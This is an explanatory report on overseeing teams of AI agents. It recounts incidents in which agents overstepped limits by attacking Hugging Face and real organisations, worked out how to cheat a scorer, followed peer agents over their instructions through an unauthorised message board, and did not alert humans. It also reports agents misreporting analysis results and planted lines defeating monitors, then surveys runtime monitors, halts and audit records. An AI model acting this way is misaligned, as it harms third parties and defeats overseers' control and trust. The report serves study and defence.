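About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task and a larger budget took over the first one's notes and started assigning work, though nobody had appointed it. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. The group also developed rules for claiming jobs, pausing one another and vetoing plans. Some agents agreed to risk failing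 their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

This coordinator had less power than an orchestrator. It could not stop other agents or choose their models or tools, and agents sometimes ignored pause requests posted on the board. Yet it directed hundreds of them, whereas agents in the controlled experiments took little notice of a teammate whose prompt named it the leader. This may be because the coordinator offered stuck agents something useful to do.

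The agents attacked another company because they were mistaken about how their test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Anyone predicting their behaviour from the actual scoring would have expected them to cheat and stop, not to attack another company.

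### Agents that followed other agents

Some agents treated what the others were doing as a reason to continue. METR quotes one that recognised the attack as outside its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent resumed. An OpenAI researcher said at the Black Hat security conference that even agents with unrelated tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time (SC Media, *Black Hat 2026*, 2026).

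It is hard to tell how much of the attack this explains. METR had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. According to these labels, 97 agents cited information about the scorer or access to it, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping peers or the group. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Those that found it may therefore have been easier to persuade than a typical agent. Vaid could separate influence from prior inclination by choosing which agents saw a cheat, but nobody controlled which agents saw the board in this attack.

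Agents also occasionally restrained one another. One found that it could email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account, and asked the group for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

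OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training. It trains its models to hand parts of a task to sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. According to its technical report, in rare cases agents learned to improvise other channels when that tool was switched off during training, and training then reinforced the habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

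According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training models to work as sub-agents was an important reason they came to defer to other agents. OpenAI is more cautious in its blog post, where it links the training to communication and says separately that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. The company is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

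The explanation is plausible. A good sub-agent accepts a brief, works on it and reports back, usually without questioning where the brief came from. A model that has learned to do this for an orchestrator might do the same for any message that looks like a brief. However, a trend within one training run is weak evidence for this explanation, because many other things change during training. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without sub-agent work. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for anyone building orchestrated systems, because they need sub-agents that follow their orchestrator's instructions but not just any model's.

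### Monitoring that was off, and warnings that changed little

OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring for these tests, according to Anderson. OpenAI says the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning "did not run" on the tests. The tests also lacked the system prompts, harness and reviewing models the company uses in its products.

OpenAI later tested these protections. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In a new test based on ExploitGym, running the models with a production harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison available, and it suggests that the configuration around a model can greatly affect its behaviour. But OpenAI designed these checks after the incident, when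 it knew what to look for.

People had also received warnings while the agents were active. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff linked to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. In early July, OpenAI replaced the shared service after an outage, which wiped the board, but the people leading the response did not realise how significant the board was. Agents had built a new one by 8 July.

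### Runs that leave something behind

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to persuade the human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and some of the prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

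One agent left accounts and public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The formulas for estimating a failure rate from repeated runs assume that one run does not affect the next, which was not true here. Dividing ten by 122 gives about 8%, but that figure does not describe what would happen in 122 runs with no contact between them. It also combines seven models, most of which did nothing of the kind. Anyone who tests an agent on the open internet has to look for what earlier runs left behind as well as reset the agent's own machine.

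### Large runs that worked

METR's investigation was itself a large multi-agent job. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to read about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed nested trees of sub-agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI.

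The investigators supervised these agents by adjusting their prompts and checking samples of their work. They took some time to notice that one agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and that another had reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had biased its analysis in those agents' favour. Even so, METR judges that people could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without such help. The investigation produced a useful account, but the investigators had to take much of it on trust.

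Software is easier to supervise when a good test exists. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how sixteen Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost about $20,000, and could compile the Linux kernel. The team had no orchestrator. Each agent picked its next job and claimed it by writing a file the others could see.

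Carlini supervised the agents mostly through tests, and improved the tests when the agents went wrong. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, much as copies of one model made the same choices in Anthropic's experiments. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile most of the kernel's files in each test, so that different agents hit different bugs.

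In the largest run, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. The result also had the strictest test, a computer check of the proof, so trust in it does not depend on how the agents divided the work or what they wrote to one another. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is a much smaller task than following what 10,000 agents did.

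In the compiler and the proof, people could leave much of the agents' behaviour unpredicted because software could check the result. The Bun rewrite, also a success, had to pass an existing set of tests. ExploitGym checked results automatically too, but the damage there came from what agents did on the way to a result, which no test of the final answer could detect. For the payment-code system, good tests can make a variable team of sub-agents acceptable for producing the patch, but they do not protect the customer records.

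### Who counts, and who decides what to publish

None of these accounts gives a failure rate for agents in ordinary use. For the Hugging Face attack, METR gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands". If it was at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the main message board. That share would still be a poor guide to customers' agents, which get fewer impossible tasks, smaller budgets and more safeguards. The success rate is no easier to work out, because a company that writes up a compiler or a proof has no reason to publish a list of the large runs it abandoned.

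Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about failures. OpenAI set the dates of METR's investigation and agreed its seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

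METR has collected 44 cases of agents escaping from tests, fabricating results or doing things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers run the models involved and analyse their training data. Researchers could then give the same agents the same impossible tasks with and without messages from other agents, and measure how much the messages affected their behaviour. METR could not run this test on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

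## Limits enforced while agents run

A harness can limit a system even if nobody knows in advance how the orchestrator will configure it, because every request to start an agent or use a tool goes through the harness first. Ordinary code can check each request against rules that people wrote before the run. Tests of these limits measure how much harm the limits prevent and how much harmless work they block.

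### What an agent may hand down

An agent should not be able to give a sub-agent more power than it holds. To enforce this, the harness can keep a grant for every agent, which lists the tools the agent may use or pass on, its token budget, its deadline and how many further levels of agents it may create. The harness then starts a new agent only if:

- its tools are a subset of those in the parent's grant
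- its deadline is no later than the parent's
- it may create fewer further levels than the parent
- the parent has enough tokens left to cover the new agent's budget, which the harness subtracts from the parent's

The grant has to include tools that an agent may only pass on, because an orchestrator like AOrchestra's cannot search or edit anything itself.

Suppose the owner of the payment-code system grants the orchestrator only three of the six tools for a tax complaint: reading files, editing files and running the tests. Each sub-agent can then have 8 possible tool sets instead of 64. With three models to choose from, that makes 24 combinations per sub-agent instead of 192, and for five sub-agents the total falls from 261 billion to about 8 million. Nobody knows which of these the orchestrator will pick, but no sub-agent can query the order database, whatever its instructions contain. The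 same is true of any agent that a sub-agent starts, at every depth, because each agent can pass on only the tools it has been granted.

A cap on how many sub-agents each agent may start doesn't limit the total by itself. If every agent may start five others, two levels of sub-agents can total 30 and three levels 155, so the harness also needs a cap on depth or on the total. Per-agent token limits have the same problem. With a limit of 200,000 tokens each, an orchestrator and its 30 sub-agents could use 6.2 million tokens. A shared budget of one million would cap their combined use at that amount, however the orchestrator divides the work.

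The subset rule compares tools by name, but a tool's name may not show everything the tool can do. A sub-agent that can edit files and run tests can write a test that opens a network connection, and so reach the web without the search tool. Withholding the search tool therefore keeps the sub-agent off the web only if the machine that runs the tests has no network access. A narrow grant can also block useful work. If a sub-agent discovers that the tax rates are in the order database, the orchestrator can't give it access, so the request has to go to the owner.

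### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

An agent can do harm with tools it is supposed to have, for instance by sending a refund to the wrong account. Rule-based monitors check how an agent uses its tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. In one example, the trigger is that an agent is about to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider. Because the example rule refers to a tool and not to a particular agent, it can apply to a sub-agent the orchestrator has just configured, provided the harness loads the monitor for every agent.

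The researchers first tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky requests in 25 categories and one rule per category. The agent wrote a program for 422 of the requests. In two categories, which account for 58 of the programs, the code did not contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. On inspection, the researchers found 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. These harmless programs all came from four categories where every flagged program was harmless.

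With AgentSpec's rules, an agent in a simulated household carried out none of the dangerous requests it was given, compared with up to 79% in a single category without them. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. With AgentSpec, a driving system also obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law. Evaluating a rule took one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical task.

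Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they tested, so these results show that the software reliably enforces a good rule. They are weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, after seeing a tenth of the cases, its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky programs and 71% of the household dangers. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a plant, and another protected only the files named in its examples.

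An agent can respond to a blocked action by choosing another unsafe one. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated that result, but it is a reason to count safe completions as well as blocked actions.

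### Rules about order

Many policies depend on what happened earlier in a run, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce these policies while the model is writing its next tool call:

1. The model starts to write a call, such as a request for the details of an order.
2. Agent-C reads the call and looks up the facts it needs, such as who placed the order.
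3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the policy into a logical formula.
4. A solver works out whether the extended trace still satisfies the policy.
5. If it does not, Agent-C discards the call and the model samples another.

With an open model, Agent-C can discard part of a call, such as the tool's name, and continue from there. Companies that host closed models do not reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to discard the whole call and send the prompt again, which makes each retry cost more. If the model runs out of retries, it receives an error message.

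The researchers tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test described before.

| Model | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the policy, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% and 100% | 71.8% and 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% and 100% | 66.1% and 70.6% |

For open models, average conformance was 37.8% with no monitor, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The rise in completed tasks may partly reflect the scoring, because tasks that unrestricted agents completed by breaking the policy count as failures.

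Full conformance means only that an agent follows the rule as someone wrote it. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the PayPal refund even though its instructions included this policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. But the published rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", and does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this, an agent could follow the rule and still break the policy.

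Agent-C also supports requirements about what must happen later, such as "close every file you open". If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, the solver detects it and the run ends with an error. The error alerts the owner to the open file but doesn't close it. This is consistent with the theory of which policies a monitor can enforce.

### False alarms from general rules

Someone has to write rules like these for each application. General rules would be easier to apply to sub-agents that nobody has described yet. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five general rules work on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money,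 sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules fired on 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and at least once in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The recordings contain no approvals, so a rule against paying without approval fires on every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking also involves moving money. A harness that records approvals should therefore do much better. Nobody measured how many harmless tasks would have failed if the rules had blocked the actions they flagged.

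A false-alarm rate of this size would make the rules useless where attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, a thousand runs would produce about 293 false alarms, and the rules would catch the attack 70% of the time, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real. An alarm must also come before the damage to prevent it. The rules fired before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful attacks, only at that call in 18%, and never in 30%.

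More specific rules can use the history of a run, for instance by checking whether a payee's details came from an earlier step. An attacker who can write into that history can defeat these rules. Kekatos and colleagues found that planting one line defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the details to come from the specific lookup that should supply them blocked this attack, without reducing detection or causing more false alarms.

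### One event stream for the whole team

A rule about order can fail if each sub-agent has its own monitor. Suppose the shop's rule is "back up the current version of a file before deleting it":

| Time | Event | Monitor with one sub-agent's events | Monitor with all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Sub-agent 1 backs up the tax-rate file | Allows | Allows |
| 10:03 | Sub-agent 2 adds a new rate to the file | Allows | Allows |
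| 10:05 | Sub-agent 1 deletes the file | Allows, since a backup exists | Blocks, since the file has changed since the backup |

Separate monitors can also cause false alarms. If sub-agent 1 backs up the file and sub-agent 2 deletes the file immediately afterwards, sub-agent 2's monitor has no record of the backup and blocks a safe deletion. To apply the rule correctly, the harness has to record all sub-agents' calls in one event stream, with the time, agent, tool and file for each call. It also has to prevent other changes to the file between the check and the deletion.

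*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that uses a stream of this kind and tracks where information could go as connections change during a run. Several of the researchers who tested the five general rules also helped to build it. The framework is designed for agents that support military staff, and it keeps a map of the computers where a record may be stored and the open channels between them. Whenever an agent asks to open a channel, the monitor checks whether any chain of open channels would lead from the record to a forbidden place. In an example about medical evacuation, opening one channel would put a casualty's record within reach of a partner organisation that is not allowed to hold it, so the monitor refuses the request before the record moves. Such a chain can have any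 number of links, so the usual logic for rules about order can't express this requirement in general.

The framework tries each call on a copy of the system's state and carries it out for real only if the result is acceptable. It combines rules about place, order and the meaning of text. In three simulated settings, the combination stopped every attack without a false alarm and took microseconds per event. When only one or two of the three kinds of rule were used, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded. Four out of five runs in which the monitor refused an action still reached an acceptable outcome. The protection fails if the monitor does not cover every tool or if an agent can forge the evidence.

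This framework tracks records as they move between computers, but not which agent started which. The same calculation could cover a team of agents if the harness treated each agent's context as a place and each brief or report as a channel. In the shop, this would prevent the leak described earlier, in which a customer's address passes from the database sub-agent through the orchestrator to a sub-agent with web search. The monitor would refuse to start whichever of the two sub-agents came second.

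That is strict, because the orchestrator reads every report and writes every brief, which connects almost everything to everything else. The owner could relax it by having ordinary code remove names and addresses from the database reports, or by finishing all web searches before any agent opens the database. Mandl and colleagues describe a similar system called APPA, which checks what a tool returns before the agent reads it and can confine untrusted data to a temporary branch with its own context.

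### Estimating the chance of a breach

A probabilistic monitor tries to intervene before a run gets close to breaking a rule. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe one that learns from recorded runs. People first choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often runs move from one state to another and estimates the probability of each move:

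*P*(*i* → *j*) = (*n*<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>i</sub> + *k*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of recorded moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the total number of recorded moves out of *i*, and *k*<sub>i</sub> is the number of different moves possible from *i*. Adding 1 prevents a possible but unrecorded move from getting a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

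For the payment-code system, the states might be "normal", "exposed" (an agent that can reach the web has customer data in its context) and "breach" (the data has left the shop). Suppose the recorded runs give these probabilities:

| From | To normal | To exposed | To breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Breach | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the exposed state, the chance of a breach in one step is 0.2, and from the normal state it is 0. The chance within two steps follows from these numbers. It is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26 from exposed and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from normal. Within three steps, it is

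exposed: 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.288

normal: 0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.044

Suppose the owner sets the monitor to intervene whenever the chance of staying safe for three steps is below 0.9. The monitor will intervene in the exposed state, where the chance is 0.712, but not in the normal state, where it is 0.956.

Now suppose the orchestrator writes a new brief that leaves out the usual warning about customer data. The true probabilities for the next step from the exposed state become 0.3 for normal, 0.2 for exposed and 0.5 for breach. The chance of a breach within three steps is then 0.635 from exposed and 0.105 from normal. The monitor still calculates 0.288 and 0.044, because its probabilities come from runs with the old brief. In the normal state, the true chance of staying safe is 0.895, so the monitor should intervene, but it doesn't.

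ProbGuard has this weakness because it learns its probabilities before deployment and does not update them during a run. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but by their analysis a statistical guarantee requires at least 185 and assumes that future runs come from the same system. At 30 runs each, learning a separate chain for each of one sub-agent's 192 combinations of model and tools would take 5,760 runs. The narrower grant of three tools would reduce this to 720, but neither number covers different instructions. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) points to monitors that measure the uncertainty of their predictions when conditions change, and suggests ignoring unreliable predictions and going back to checking what has already happened.

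In tests with a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent early made it safe mostly by preventing it from working. Warnings kept much more of the useful work but left one run in seven unsafe. With stored results, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

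The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. At 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75%, and at 0.7 it was 100%. A threshold therefore needs testing on harmless runs as well as dangerous ones.

### When the model proposes and fixed code decides

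The harness can also let agents work freely on a copy and use fixed code to decide which result becomes official. Mandl and colleagues call the part of a process where this happens a Controlled Variation Space. Inside it, the agents' messages, patches and test results are only working material. A result that passes the gate described earlier becomes the starting point for the next stage. The shop could have one stage for finding the fault, another for writing the patch and a third for publishing it, and the team of sub-agents in each stage could change from run to run.

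A stage does not need a gate after every model call if differences between the calls affect nothing outside the stage and a monitor controls irreversible actions. Mandl and colleagues illustrate the design with regulated software development but do not report how well such gates work in practice.

An action that is safe when an agent proposes it may be unsafe by the time the software carries it out, because other people and programs can change the official state while the agent is planning. For example, an agent might propose making a saved copy of a database the live version, and the copy might then fail a validation check before the switch happens. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen operations of this kind on a real database system, with scripted changes timed to arrive just before the write.

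| Question the code asks at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

None of these checks let an unsafe write through in 3,520 decisions each when the danger involved a declared condition. Checking first and writing in a separate step was no better than not checking, with 45.5% unsafe writes in both cases, because the test forced a change between the two steps. But the most precise check missed all five of the extra hazards that fell outside its declared conditions. Like AgentSpec's rules, it can catch only dangers that someone thought of beforehand.

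Zheng and colleagues also compared two ways of detecting that a record had changed. When the harness stored the version the agent had read, no unsafe writes got through. When the code relied on the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because models sometimes wrote a different number that happened to match the changed record. The rate was highest for Phi-4-mini, at 14.7%. As with the planted payee details, the check depends on reliable evidence, so the harness should keep that evidence itself.

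### Stopping everything at once

When limits on individual agents fail, an operator may need to stop a whole job. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The operator can use it without knowing how the agents are organised. It would also stop agents that had formed a group on their own, as in the attack on Hugging Face, provided they belonged to the job.

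In thirty-five seconds, 1,200 agents that each make one tool call every ten seconds can make 4,200 calls. Stopping the model's output also does not undo an action or recall a command a tool is already carrying out. The halt only limits how long an incident lasts, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand. Someone also has to order the halt. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about an unauthorised message board and let the run continue, and a faster stop would not have changed that decision. A deadline or token budget is cruder, but it takes effect even if no one notices a problem.

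### Rules that need judgement

All of these methods need conditions that software can evaluate, and many important rules can't be written that way. Code can check whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether its disclosure to a customer is adequate. Designers often use code to enforce the clear rules and leave the others to a person or another model. Something then has to sort the rules, and in a system that writes new instructions during a run, the obvious candidate is a model.

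Models are unreliable at judging which rules a fixed procedure can settle. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) broke rules from six sources into 832 separate conditions and asked four models which ones a fixed procedure could settle. Agreement between models, measured by κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text from the EU AI Act and a US financial regulator. Of 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as ones that code could settle, while Llama-3.1-70B classified 145 that way.

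Using a model to check a rule that code could check does less harm than using code to apply a rule that needs judgement. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. If a model checks the dates, the firm wastes a little money. If code decides whether a conflict is "material", it may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody learns that nobody made the judgement. Escalation does not help, because the system never escalates a rule that it has classed as checkable by code.

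No model was consistently the most cautious. Of the conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o assigned only 1% to code in regulatory text but 71% in an AI agent's operating rules, the highest share among the four models. Such rules often sound mechanical because they refer to named database fields. All four models tended to assign conditions in these rules to code, and a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did so in 92% of cases. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them more accurate.

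The error rates are uncertain because a language model supplied most of the reference answers for the real rules and only 24 of the agent's rules needed judgement. The disagreement does not depend on those answers, and it was also large on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted independently.

Rhodes proposes a remedy called COVER. Several models sort the conditions, and only those that every model classifies as checkable go forward. On the agent's rules, 17% of these unanimous choices were still wrong, so a model then writes the check and software tests it. The check must read only fields that the agent cannot write, give a different answer when those fields change, and give the same answer when only the record's wording changes. These tests remove most of the wrongly accepted conditions, but they also reject some that code could have settled. Asking another model to confirm the sorting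 did not work, because it tended to miss the same errors.

The owner of the payment-code system can avoid much of the problem by sorting a short list of rules by hand. Tool grants, budgets and the ban on editing outside the payment folder are all clearly checkable. The problem returns when the orchestrator writes a new prohibition into a brief, such as "do not make refunds more confusing for customers", and no person has decided how to enforce it. Code cannot check whether a patch is confusing, but it can still require a judgement from someone with authority by blocking publication until a developer has approved that exact version. This works only if no agent can write the approval itself.

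## Audit records and approval in advance

Suppose a patch from the payment-code system passes its tests and a developer approves it, but a week later customers complain about refunds on discounted items. An auditor can then ask which agents worked on the patch, what the orchestrator told them and who approved it. Nobody could have answered the first two questions before the run, when an approver could examine only what people had already set: the orchestrator's own instruction, the lists of models and tools, the limits in the harness and the tests a patch has to pass.

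### What a record has to contain

To reconstruct the run, the auditor needs an entry for every agent, listing its parent (the agent that started it), instruction, context, tools, model version and settings. The entry should then list the agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. It needs the exact model version because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. It also has to preserve the context as the agent received it. If it only points to a file in the shop's code and someone later edits that file, the auditor will read the wrong text.

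The harness should write all this, since agents sometimes report work they have not done, as Shapira and colleagues saw.

Zhang has published a schema for such records in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A record must contain identifiers for the run and the task, rewards, costs, a list of events, and a list of links between those events, called edges. The invented example below uses these parts and some of Zhang's event types, but the details inside each event are made up for the shop.

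```json
{
  "trace_id": "run-0412",
  "task_id": "tax-on-partial-refunds",
  "events": [
    {"id": 1, "type": "orchestrator_decision",
     "agent": "orchestrator", "content_ref": "decision-1.txt"},
    {"id": 2, "type": "safety_event", "agent": "harness",
     "blocked_pair": ["web_search", "order_database"]},
    {"id": 3, "type": "spawn", "agent": "sub-1",
     "parent": "orchestrator", "model": "medium-2026-10-03",
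     "settings": {"max_steps": 50},
     "tools": ["read_files", "edit_files"],
     "content_ref": "brief-and-context-1.txt"},
    {"id": 4, "type": "tool_call", "agent": "sub-1",
     "tool": "edit_files", "content_ref": "patch-1.txt"},
    {"id": 5, "type": "human_intervention",
     "agent": "developer-7", "approved": "patch-1.txt"}
  ],
  "edges": [
    {"from": 1, "to": 2, "type": "causal"},
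    {"from": 1, "to": 3, "type": "spawn"},
    {"from": 3, "to": 4, "type": "causal"},
    {"from": 4, "to": 5, "type": "temporal"}
  ],
  "rewards": [{"name": "tests_passed", "value": 1}],
  "costs": {"tokens": 18400}
}
```

The orchestrator requested a forbidden pair of tools, and the harness blocked the request. The orchestrator then started a sub-agent with narrower access. The sub-agent edited the code, and a developer approved the patch. The schema includes rewards because Zhang designed it for research on training orchestrators, but the reward field can also hold test results.

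Each "content_ref" points to text stored elsewhere, so a company can share the structure of a run without revealing private prompts, passwords or tool outputs. A record can therefore be valid even if nobody can read the brief any more. An auditor who wants to know whether the brief mentioned discounted items needs the file, so the company has to keep those files for as long as it keeps the record. Zhang's accompanying validator checks only the core structure.

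Many companies will start from logging software they already have. AAIF's *Agent observability what to track first* (2026) describes conventions from OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. The conventions, which were still experimental in mid-2026, define an entry for each agent, model call and tool call. Each entry can include its parent's identifier, so software can rebuild the run as a tree. If agents run in separate systems that log independently, each system's log covers only part of the run, and the parts stay separate unless the systems pass along a shared identifier with the work, according to AGNTCY's *Observe SDK*, the documentation for an open-source logging tool.

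Even a complete tree shows only which agent started which, so it would not have shown the message board that connected the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack. Zhang's edges can link any two events, including a message and a later action, as long as the harness records what each agent reads.

### Replaying a run and executing it again

To replay a run, software feeds the recorded model outputs and tool results back through the harness in their original order. No model runs, so the replay takes very little compute and follows the same path every time. An auditor can step through it to check that the harness applied its rules. Executing the run again calls the models and tools afresh, which produces a new sample and may produce a different team. A good result from the second run therefore doesn't show that the first went well, nor does a different result show that the record is wrong.

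Replay can also test a new rule on old runs, but only up to the first action the rule would have blocked. Suppose the owner bans edits to the tax table, and a replay shows that the ban would have stopped a sub-agent's twelfth tool call. The rest of the record comes from a run in which the edit went through, so it doesn't show what the sub-agent would have done after a refusal.

Repeating a run exactly would require a deterministic server, stored seeds, the same tool results and a model that is still available. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is no longer available. Mandl and colleagues argue that a controlled process does not need exact repetition. They propose recording each run's approved starting state, the path the agents took, the gate's decision and the resulting state. With these records, an auditor can explain why the shop's live code changed even if no later run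 produces the same patch.

### Which agent made the difference

Traces are useful for sorting failures by type. *MAD*, a dataset of 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent systems, labels each run for 14 kinds of failure. It is harder to work out from a trace what caused a failure or a success. If the orchestrator started a reviewer and the patch succeeded, the trace shows what the reviewer did but not whether the patch would have succeeded without the reviewer.

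Zhang expresses the missing quantity as a difference between two averages:

E[*R* | *G*<sub>≤t</sub>, start] − E[*R* | *G*<sub>≤t</sub>, don't start]

Here *R* is the result of the run and *G*<sub>≤t</sub> is everything in the trace up to the decision. An auditor can estimate both averages from recorded runs alone only if the orchestrator sometimes chose each option in comparable situations. Otherwise the auditor has to add assumptions.

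Simply comparing runs with and without a reviewer can give the wrong answer. Suppose 200 recorded runs of the payment-code system look like this:

| Complaints | Successes with a reviewer | Successes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 44 of 80 (55%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| All | 63 of 100 (63%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |

The system succeeds more often with a reviewer on both easy and hard complaints. The reviewer seems harmful in the overall figures only because the orchestrator mostly starts one when the complaint is hard. If it started one for every hard complaint, the records would contain no hard case without a reviewer, and no analysis of them could show whether the reviewer helps with hard complaints.

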